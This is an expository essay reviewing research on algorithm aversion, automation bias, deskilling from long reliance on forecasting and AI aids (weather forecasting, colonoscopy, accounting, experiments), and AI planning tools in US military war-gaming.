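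Expertise makes people less willing to take advice from either people or algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on a weight estimate and three forecasts of world and business events. The professionals gave little weight to either kind of advice, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The accuracy result is based on only three events. One was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and the advice put the chance at 12%. The event happened, so ignoring the advice was right.

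Another explanation, which Logg and Rachel Schlund offered in a 2024 preprint, is that people say they would avoid algorithms in hypothetical cases but use them when making real judgments. This may explain some survey results, but not the 2015 experiments, in which people gave up real money.

Demand planners see the software's errors every week, compare its forecasts with their own, and consider themselves experts. It is therefore unsurprising that planners at the British food company changed nearly all of the forecasts.

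### Managers and the AI label

Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that the usual experiment exaggerates aversion to algorithms because it asks people to discard a forecast they have worked on. Senior managers more often have to combine forecasts from several sources. The researchers therefore asked 138 people with business experience to act as a division's head of finance and report expected sales growth. One accountant forecast 4.2%, and a second source, either another accountant or an algorithm, forecast 5.9%. The second source's past record was either as good as the first's or much better, with total errors of 7.3 percentage points against the first's 16.7.

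The average answers ranged only from 4.66% to 4.88% and did not differ significantly between the human and the algorithm. This is good evidence against a strong dislike of algorithms in this situation, but with about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a weak one.

Kotzian and colleagues found signs of a subtler bias. People rated the second source as better when it was a person with a better record, but not clearly so when it was an algorithm with the same record. The result for the human source was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and an effect that is clear in one group but not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. The researchers report the same pattern in a second experiment with 204 people and a wider gap in accuracy. Trust in the source didn't predict how much people used its forecast, and explaining how the source made the forecast didn't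 significantly increase its use.

More strikingly, managers made little use of the accuracy records. Kotzian and colleagues expected a rational manager to report 5.9% when the second source was much more accurate. Giving some weight to the first accountant's forecast would be reasonable, since a less accurate forecast can still contain information. But the average manager in those groups reported less than 4.9%, which is closer to the less accurate forecast, even when the more accurate one came from a human. A company that prints accuracy figures next to each forecast shouldn't assume that its managers will act on them.

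People may also react differently to a machine forecast when it is labelled "AI". For *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. At the retailer, planners made significantly larger changes to the AI system's forecasts. In the laboratory, the label had no significant effect by itself. In both settings, however, people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI.

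The researchers attribute this to people expecting more of AI and being more disappointed when it does badly. That fits the high expectations of the people who thought a simple model would rank 30 of 50 states perfectly. The best response to two forecasts with identical records is the same, so the people in the laboratory must have overreacted to the AI or underreacted to the older model. The field result is harder to interpret because the retailer changed the system as well as the label. Planners may have made larger changes because the new system was unfamiliar or made different kinds of mistakes.

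McKinley and colleagues found that the planners tended to lower the AI system's forecasts when they were too high and raise them when they were too low. They also found that the planners made smaller changes as the system improved, so the planners weren't simply hostile to it.

A supervisor who reviews planners' changes may not correct the bias. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) studied people who had to choose between an AI demand forecast and a planner's revision of it. They found signs of overoptimism even when participants were told how likely revisions were to improve the forecast.

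### When people stop checking

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a depot manager might see a forecast for a quiet night and go home without looking at the gauge, and the yard floods. In a commission error, a person follows the machine against other evidence. For example, a shop manager might approve the ordering software's proposal of 600 cartons of milk for a Monday, despite a sign on the door that the shop will be closed.

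Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed in 1999 that people can rely too much on a computer's advice. In a simulated flying task, all participants had instruments that were always right. Some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. The participants with the computer were worse at monitoring. They missed events that it didn't report, and they followed recommendations that contradicted both the instruments and their training.

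Pilots and other professionals make these errors too. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people are most likely to neglect monitoring an automated task when they have other work to do at the same time, as most planners do.

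Not checking can also be sensible. Suppose the flood forecast is badly wrong one night in 200, and checking it against the gauge and the drains takes 20 minutes. The manager would spend about 67 hours to catch one error. That is clearly worth it if the ground floor is full of insulin, but probably not if it is full of garden furniture. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers shouldn't call people complacent unless they check less often than the best strategy requires. But the best strategy depends on how often the forecast is wrong, and a manager who has stopped looking at the gauge won't notice that errors have risen from one night in 200 to one in 20 until the floods start.

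### Can a better aid lead to worse decisions?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models when people check an AI's advice. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good enough, and an AI system gives a signal that is stronger for some candidates than for others. The recruiter can follow the signal without effort, or study the application and be certain of the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, and studying the application takes effort valued at C on the same scale. The recruiter therefore studies the application only when the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C.

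A more accurate AI misjudges fewer candidates, but the recruiter also accepts more of its answers unchecked. The model's formulas combine these two effects as follows when C = 0.1 and half of the candidates are good enough.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions accepted unchecked | Mistakes per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0% | 0 |
| 75% | 20% | 10 |
| 87.5% | 59% | 16 |
| 99% | 98% | 2 |

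When the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%, mistakes go up by more than half. The recruiter is still acting rationally, because the better AI reduces the share of applications to study from 80% to 41%, and the time saved matters more to the recruiter than the extra mistakes. The employer is worse off only if it cares more about mistakes, relative to the recruiter's time, than the recruiter does.

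The model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, so an AI can save work but cannot improve accuracy. Dell'Acqua argues that the conflict between accuracy and effort would remain even if careful recruiters sometimes made mistakes, although recruiters with a useless AI would then no longer get perfect results.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. They judged candidates only on mathematical ability, which an international survey of adult skills had measured, so there was a right answer for every candidate. Recruiters were randomly given a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and they knew which they had.

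Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. They also got better at working with it as the task went on, and Dell'Acqua reports that they judged candidates more accurately than recruiters with the better AI. These effects came from the more experienced recruiters. With the perfect AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, presumably because they overrode it more.

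The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, works out these figures from its results.

| Help given | Recruiters' accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better AI | 74.4% | 85% |

Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have scored 85%. The recruiters in the experiment scored about ten points lower, so they must have rejected its advice in at least one decision in ten, and they were usually wrong to do so. They relied on the AI too much by putting in less effort, but also too little by overriding it too often. Collins concludes that an employer should take the recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense if the résumé contains everything relevant, but less so if recruiters sometimes know something that the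 AI doesn't, which the experiment gave them little chance to show.

Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the difference in accuracy again. The evidence was statistically weak, and the instructions for the two AIs differed in several ways besides the percentages. For example, they used "very well" to describe how one had performed and "well" for the other. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which matter more for whether people can catch a rare failure.

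### Taking over when the machine fails

When an aid fails, its users have to take over, and they may not know enough about the situation to do so. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a car navigation task in which an expert system advised some participants and made the decisions for others. When the system failed, people who had understood less of the situation took longer to decide. People working under full automation still perceived the basic facts but were worse at saying what the facts meant. This loss of understanding was smaller when people kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely occurred because people who only monitor a task process information passively. The depot manager might still read the gauge but no longer work out what it means for the yard drain.

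In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects the people using it. The degree is higher when a machine takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or leaves people less control within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to decrease. But people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, comparing a higher degree of automation to a taller tree, which falls harder.

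The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, as when a shop moves from sales forecasts to recommended orders. A manager who gets only the forecast still has to think about stock, waste and deliveries to decide what to order, and that thinking may keep the manager able to notice a bad number. Automating the order can still be worthwhile if failures are rare enough for the routine gains to outweigh the harm they cause.

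Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned in 2020 whether the lumberjack effect exists in complex workplaces. They had licensed operators run a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant with different degrees of automation, and didn't find the expected trade-off. The operators knew the plant well, whereas many laboratory studies use people who have just learned a simple task. An experienced operator may have enough other sources of information to keep track of a plant while the automation runs it.

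Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation used and to how the study assessed situation awareness, and pointed out that it didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have shown a trade-off. The study may also have had too few operators to detect an effect, and the operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect. These are serious objections to treating the study as a refutation, but they don't show that the effect occurs in real plants, and Wickens and colleagues called for more research there. The trade-off is well supported for fairly simple laboratory tasks but unsettled for experts doing complicated work.

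Neither kind of study closely resembles planning. An operator may have seconds or minutes to respond to a failure, while a demand planner usually has hours or days, so being slow to take over matters less in planning. But an alarm often alerts a control room operator to a failure, whereas a sales forecast of 600 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A planner who doesn't know what the number should be has no reason to use the extra time to check it.

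## Does long reliance on forecasts weaken human judgment?

A planner who can't tell whether a sales forecast of 600 is sensible may never have known what the number should be, or may have forgotten after years of accepting the software's forecasts. Weather forecasters had computer forecasts long before most planners did, and some were worrying about such forgetting in the 1970s.

### Snellman's warning

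Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's western region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that US forecasters were becoming communicators who passed automated guidance on to the public. He credited computers with the great improvement in forecasts since the late 1950s. But by then a forecaster could come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology, and many did. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly.

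Snellman thought that offices encouraged the habit of following the guidance by the way they treated mistakes. Forecasters who departed from it usually got criticism when they were wrong but seldom got praise when they were right. Suppose a forecaster changes the guidance ten times in a month and improves it seven times. The public gets better forecasts, but the forecaster gets three complaints and perhaps one thank-you, while a colleague who changes nothing gets no complaints.

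Snellman's evidence that forecasts were suffering was thin, as he partly admitted. The national centre's 30-hour pressure charts, which people prepared with the help of computer models, improved dramatically after 1958 but stopped improving after 1969. Forecasters might have become so impressed by the guidance that they put less of their own work into the charts. Or the guidance might have improved little after a new model arrived in 1966, and forecasters might have reached the limit of what they could add to it. Snellman thought both explanations were probably partly right. In Chicago, the share of correct forecasts slipped for six years and then rose for two. He read the slip as a possible sign of the cancer and the rise as a possible result of better guidance, but said he would need more information to be confident.

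The western region's rain forecasts gave him a better case. From the winter of 1972–73, the guidance on the chance of rain kept improving while the forecasters' final versions improved little, so their lead shrank. On 1 December 1975 the region began ranking its nine forecast offices by how much they improved on the guidance's Brier score, and sending them the results every week. Measuring each office against its own guidance made it fair to compare rainy Seattle with dry Phoenix. These are the results for the first winter (lower scores are better).

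| Hours ahead | Guidance | Forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 0.101 | 0.082 | 18.7% |
| 12–24 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 10.7% |
| 24–36 | 0.120 | 0.111 | 7.3% |

Overall, the forecasters beat the guidance by 11.9%. The margin at individual offices ranged from 7.8% to 22.6%. San Francisco had the largest, which Snellman attributed partly to the satellite film loops its forecasters could watch at any time. For forecasts more than 12 hours ahead, the region's lead over the guidance was the largest it had ever been.

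The forecasters recovered quickly, which is a reason to doubt that they had lost much skill. People who had forgotten how to forecast rain would be unlikely to relearn it within four months because of a weekly ranking. They probably still knew how but had stopped making the effort, which is easier to fix. However, the evidence for this comes from one winter, with no similar region that went without a ranking. The ranking also counted only two places in each office's area, so forecasters may have worked harder on those two and less on the rest. They also had the guidance throughout, so the scores can't show how well they would have done without it.

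The choice of score mattered too. In 1976 the region also compared forecasts for airports. The forecasters had predicted 28% of the cases in which cloud fell below 1,000 feet, and the guidance had predicted 11%. But the two scored about the same under the Weather Service's official method, so a manager who looked only at that score would have concluded that the forecasters added nothing.

Reliance on guidance kept growing, and *The Future of Humans*, a later article by a group of meteorologists, says it became particularly evident in the National Weather Service from the late 1990s, when forecasters began using model output to fill in the grid of numbers from which they work. In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) expect that as inputs become more accurate, forecasters will eventually control the numbers only for high-impact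 events. Their article draws on webinars and panel discussions, so it records professional opinion and doesn't test anyone's skill. Snellman had already asked whether such an arrangement could work, comparing it to expecting an athlete to perform in the big game without ever practising.

### Losing the practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to expect the athlete to fail. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator takes over if something goes wrong.

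Bainbridge starts from the fact that physical skills get worse without use and that people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and a classroom course without practical exercises can't replace that. An operator who was once experienced may therefore be inexperienced after years of watching a screen. Yet the operator has to take over when the plant is behaving oddly, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on training.

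The loss of judgment may not show until the staff change. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. The depot's first manager to receive flood forecasts had spent years reading the river gauge and knows that the yard drain backs up at three metres. A successor who has always had the forecast may never learn this. A study of the first manager would find little wrong, even if the depot would have problems as soon as that manager retired.

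This argument is about what is likely, and it can't be used to estimate how quickly or how much people forget. Planning also differs from running a plant in a way that could help people keep their skills, because the depot manager sees what the river does every day, whether or not a machine predicted it. A manager who checks the gauge, then the forecast, and then the river the next morning might learn more quickly than one with no forecast. Long reliance could therefore, in principle, weaken or strengthen judgment, and finding out which requires a clear definition of what to measure.

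### Four effects of an aid

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects. Each compares how well people would do at the same moment after different histories with the aid:

- The overall effect (they call it global) compares people who have always had the aid with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people using the aid for the first time with people who have never had it.
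- The habituation effect compares people who have always had the aid with people using it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the aid after using it all along with people who have never had it.

Comparisons of people's judgment with and without forecasting software have to be made at the same point in time, because judgment changes for other reasons too. A planner will usually judge outcomes better in the third year on the job than in the first, with or without the software.

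Suppose planners who have never had an aid make the right decision 70% of the time.

| History | Success now |
|---|---|
| Never aided | 70% |
| Aided for the first time | 80% |
| Aided throughout | 82% |
| Aided until now, then unaided | 64% |

The overall effect is 82 − 70, or +12 points, which is the sum of the immediate effect (+10) and the habituation effect (+2). The skilling effect is 64 − 70, or −6 points. A positive skilling effect would mean that people had learned something from the aid that they could use without it.

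In this example the aid makes people worse at working alone, but an employer might reasonably not care. Suppose the aid is missing in 1% of cases. Compared with never having it, the organisation gains 12 points in 99% of cases and loses 6 points in the other 1%. If each case without the aid matters w times as much as an ordinary case, the loss cancels the gain when

0.01 × w × 6 = 0.99 × 12,

so w is 198. A failed flood forecast on the worst night of the decade might matter 198 times as much as an ordinary one. A missing milk forecast wouldn't. If the aid were missing in 10% of cases, w would be only 18.

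This calculation leaves out what happens when the aid is present but wrong. The 82% is an average, and success rates can differ greatly between cases where the aid is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose the aid is wrong in a tenth of cases, and that long-time users succeed in only 10% of those but in 90% of the others. Their average is still 82%. If people who have never had the aid succeed 70% of the time in both groups of cases, the aid lowers success by 60 points in a tenth of cases and raises it by 20 points in the rest. The cases where it is wrong need to matter only three times as much as the others to cancel the gain. Some of the loss would come from people not checking the forecast, and some from people who check but no longer know what to look for. The skilling effect can't separate these two causes, because removing the aid also removes the temptation to follow it.

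Few experiments are set up to measure any of this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic aids and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the aid. A common design switches the aid on and off at random from one decision to the next. If people in such a trial depended on the aid as much as the long-time users in the example, the trial would compare 82% with the aid to 64% without it. It would show a gain of 18 points instead of the real 12, because using the aid had made their unaided judgment worse.

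Their alternative is to assign people at random to several groups. Some always have the aid, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some have it from the beginning and lose it at different times. Comparing the people who lose the aid with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. But spreading people across so many groups makes each comparison less precise.

### Colonoscopy without the aid

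The best-known field study of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system at the end of 2021. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

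| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

The study had no group of doctors who continued to work without AI over the same months, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the many other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who suggests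 that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer adenomas, but the study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The last column of the table gives some support to this explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have been clearly higher than the old 28.4%. It was slightly lower, although that difference could be chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection with and without AI, which is what happened. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had come to depend on it and did worse when it was off. Wang and Baiocchi describe this problem with on-and-off designs. It explains why AI might help less than the trials found, but not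 why doctors with AI did no better than they had before it arrived.

Another criticism seems weaker. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, neither of which fell significantly. But adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a 20% drop that nearly matches the proportional drop in the detection rate, and the study was too small to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas stayed level, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth.

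Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on the system to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and say it isn't harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the system is off or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the letter offers no evidence that the Polish doctors got better at anything else. In a reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues say they meant the study to generate hypotheses, and they ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

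### An accounting firm without its software

A case from an accounting firm in northern Europe shows more clearly what losing a skill is like, although the loss was not measured. The firm's accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which lose value over time. The work is difficult because company accounts and tax forms follow different rules. If small differences go uncorrected for several years, they can grow into a large mismatch that is hard to trace. Software did this work automatically for seven years. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the job by hand.

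For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed 16 people in and around the firm, some of them several times. They planned to ask about accountants' work and professional identity, but unexpectedly learned about the forgotten skill when three experienced accountants said they were struggling. The team leader said, "our skills had eroded". The accountants had to relearn the work by doing it, which was slow.

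The researchers used the interviews to build a model of how the loss of skill reinforced itself. As the accountants relied more on the software, they became complacent and paid less attention to what it was doing, whether they could still do the work themselves, and whether the results were right. They then knew less, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. The firm as a whole became complacent too. While the software worked, the accountants and their managers could have missed the problem because the output looked the same as before.

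If the interviews are accurate, the case shows that people can lose a professional skill without knowing it. But nobody tested the accountants before the firm adopted the software or after it stopped using it, and people who are annoyed about losing a useful tool may exaggerate how helpless they feel without it. The researchers also studied this firm because something had gone wrong there, so the case can't show how often such losses happen. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the case, also covers how the firm recovered. A loss that people can repair by practising is much less serious if they have time to practise. The accountants had some time, but a depot manager who discovers the problem on the night of a flood has none.

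### Experiments that take the aid away

Several recent experiments gave randomly chosen people an AI assistant and later removed it, which makes its effects clearer. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked through 12 problems with or without AI, then did three more without it. Those with AI solved more of the first 12 and gave up less often. Once the AI was removed, they solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had it. More people had dropped out of the group without AI, which could have exaggerated the gap, so the researchers addressed this in a second experiment. In reading tasks, people also gave up sooner and did worse on their own right after using AI briefly.

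This is a negative skilling effect by Wang and Baiocchi's definition, but a dozen questions is too few for people to forget how to read. The group without AI had had more practice at the task. The AI users had also got used to quick answers, and some of them seem to have been unwilling rather than unable to make the effort. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference would last a week, let alone what several years of use would do.

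*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises two other experiments, which tested people who were still learning. In one, high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did better on the practice problems than students without it, but worse when they later worked alone. A version of the AI that guided students largely avoided this harm. In the other, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. These people are more like the depot's second manager than the first, because they failed to gain a skill rather than losing one.

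The same paper describes a study in which people used AI over several weeks to check whether claims were true, a task closer to catching a bad forecast. The AI helped while people were using it, but their accuracy before each session didn't measurably improve, and their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI got worse over the weeks. That decline is worrying, but the results from before each session suggest that people started about as capable as before, so part of the harm may have worn off between sessions.

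In some studies people choose whether to use the aid, which makes the results harder to interpret. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. In the final stage, when nobody had AI, people who had asked for its help earlier solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers randomly varied how much it cost to ask for help, but each person still decided whether to ask, and people who were worse at the puzzles may have asked more often.

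Some people do better after using an aid. In an experiment that Benjamin Lira and colleagues reported in 2025, people who had practised writing cover letters with an AI tool wrote better letters without it a day later than people who had practised alone. The tool probably helped by showing them good letters to imitate. Margondai and colleagues cite two older reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

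How people use the aid therefore seems to matter a great deal. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who got feedback meant to help them decide when to hand work to the AI later scored close to people who had never used the AI. The paper says that earlier assistants that withheld the answer had also prevented loss of skill, but had not yet improved skill beyond what people achieved working without AI. Preventing the loss is still valuable, because people can then benefit from the aid while they use it without lastingly weakening their skills.

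People probably learn less from a machine forecast than from a model letter. A model letter shows a writer how a good letter opens and what it leaves out. A sales forecast of 600 doesn't show how the software arrived at it, so a planner who wants to learn from it has to work backwards from the number.

### Confidence and skill

People's own reports are unreliable evidence of lost skill, because how capable people feel may not match how capable they are. The accountants didn't notice their loss until the software was gone. One then described feeling unsure how to do the work, which may reflect lost knowledge, lost confidence or both.

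*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with results among students and staff at a German institute, where the share of participants using AI daily rose from 52% to 96% over six months. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8% of answers were right, but 82.4% of people believed theirs was.

The study doesn't show that six months of AI use made people overconfident. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 47.8% between the easiest problem and the hardest, not between the beginning of the study and the end. People without AI are often overconfident about hard problems too. Each wave had only 21 to 36 participants, not all of the same people took part in every wave, and there was no comparison group. Participants could also use ChatGPT, so their answers don't measure unaided skill.

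Good results with an aid are also a poor guide to how well someone will do without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who had used AI later scored 0.22 items a minute lower on their own than expected from their aided scores, while people who hadn't used it scored 0.15 higher than expected from their earlier scores. An employer who promoted the person with the best results using the software might therefore choose the one least able to work without it.

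### How much of this concerns forecasting?

Most of this evidence concerns other kinds of work: finding growths in the bowel, calculating depreciation, solving puzzles and learning mathematics. Of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 149 were medical. Snellman's figures concern forecasting, but they measure what forecasters added to the guidance, not how well they could forecast without it.

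Aviation may be a closer comparison to planning than it first appears, because research on pilots has looked at manual skills and thinking skills separately. Margondai and colleagues summarise research in which pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The finding on manual skills is disputed. In their reply on the colonoscopy study, Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which heavy automation did reduce them. The decline in thinking skills matters more to planners, whose work consists almost entirely of tracking, diagnosing and deciding.

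Some evidence also suggests that forecasters can keep their skills for a long time. Almost 50 years after Snellman's warning, hurricane forecasters were still better than their computer guidance at predicting sudden strengthening. They work hard on every storm and learn within days how each forecast turned out. A planner who approves several hundred product forecasts in a morning can't give each one that much effort and doesn't learn the results as quickly.

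Weather offices would find it hard to measure the skilling effect exactly as Wang and Baiocchi define it, because that requires forecasters who have never had guidance, and few if any remain. A retailer just introducing forecasting software could measure it by giving the software to randomly chosen planners, taking it away from some of them after a year, and comparing those planners' forecasts with the forecasts of planners who never had it. To learn whether long use also makes people worse at noticing errors, the retailer would have to leave the software in place, mix in some wrong forecasts, and count how many of them the planners caught before anyone ordered the stock.

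## What changes when a machine forecasts the results of military plans?

A military staff may carry out only a handful of its plans in a generation, whereas a retailer learns every evening what its shops sold and can therefore test its planners by giving them a few wrong forecasts. The staff has to learn about most of its plans before anyone uses them, and officers do much of that learning while working out what a plan would lead to. Machines are now starting to do some of this forecasting.

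### How a staff compares plans

A staff is the group of officers who help a commander plan and run operations. It is divided into sections that each follow one subject, such as intelligence, supplies or communications, because one commander can't absorb all the information. When a mission arrives, the staff lists what it knows, what limits it, and what it has to assume where facts are missing. It then develops several courses of action, or candidate plans that differ in some important way, and drops any that break a basic constraint, such as a plan that needs more fuel than the force has.

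The next step is war-gaming, which is an integral part of planning under US joint doctrine, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. Some officers play their own side and others play the enemy. The first group makes a move, the second responds, and the first replies. The staff then scores the plans against criteria such as speed and risk and recommends one to the commander.

Suppose a force has ten days to get supplies to a town. Plan A uses a bridge and takes four days, while Plan B uses a mountain road and takes five. Plan A looks better until the officer playing the enemy destroys the bridge on day three, with half of the supplies still to cross. The staff works out that engineers, who are busy elsewhere, would need four days to arrive and four more to build a temporary bridge, so it would open on day 11, a day too late.

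The staff may still choose Plan A, but they now know that it assumes the bridge will survive, that it depends on engineers nobody had considered part of the plan, and that enemy patrols near the river would be a sign to send the convoys by the mountain road. An officer needs this knowledge to judge the plan once it is under way, so a war game can be more valuable than the plan it produces.

If software recommends Plan A with an 85% chance of success, the recommendation may be better than the staff's own, but the officers who receive it may not learn that the 85% depends on a bridge. The software could print a list of assumptions, but people may not remember a list as well as a problem they had to solve themselves. In laboratory research on automation, people understood a situation less well when a machine made more of the decisions. This gives some reason to think so, though the tasks were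 much simpler than planning a campaign.

War games run by hand also have faults. The officers who play the enemy are the planners' colleagues and went to the same schools. A staff in a hurry may test only its favourite plan, and only against the enemy's most likely response. What the staff learns also doesn't always reach the commander. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need.

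### The Air Force experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of short experiments called DASH, in which software teams built planning tools and tested them with military operators. The Air Force reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools in the second experiment made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Breaking Defense (2025) described one comparison in which software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked, and Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

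Checking could take longer than planning did. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said that a single adjustment would have raised this to over 90%. At 70%, 90 of the 300 solutions to a problem would be faulty, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300. In practice, a staff would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, and because of the optimizer's curse, the forecasts for those few are the most likely to be too optimistic.

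The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the best-known result. Six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as moving aircraft to new bases. The Air Force's official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these figures.

| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
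| Share viable and tactically valid | 97% (best tools) | 48% |

The comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best machine results against typical human ones, and Henley gives no scores for the weaker tools. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Air Force training doesn't typically cover this kind of scenario, so the people had little practice at it. Richards and Arrington add that the company behind the 97% cleaned up the data and translated the written material before giving its software the problem. The organisers also had to introduce weather effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed.

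Henley doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. One of the operators, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

These are reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, but probably not its existence. More than half of the human plans failed, and a tool that catches such failures in a minute is useful.

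The experiment shows that software can quickly produce viable plans, which Richards and Arrington define as plans that could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Plan A was viable in this sense, since the trucks had enough fuel and the bridge was standing. The experiment doesn't show, however, that the software can predict how a plan would fare against an enemy who responds, which is what war games are meant to test.

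### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a more ambitious project for the large headquarters that plan whole campaigns. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to build a prototype with software from Anduril and a language model from Microsoft. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were due to receive it first. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), the programme's lead complained that staffs spend hours gathering data and said the aim was to give headquarters more time to think.

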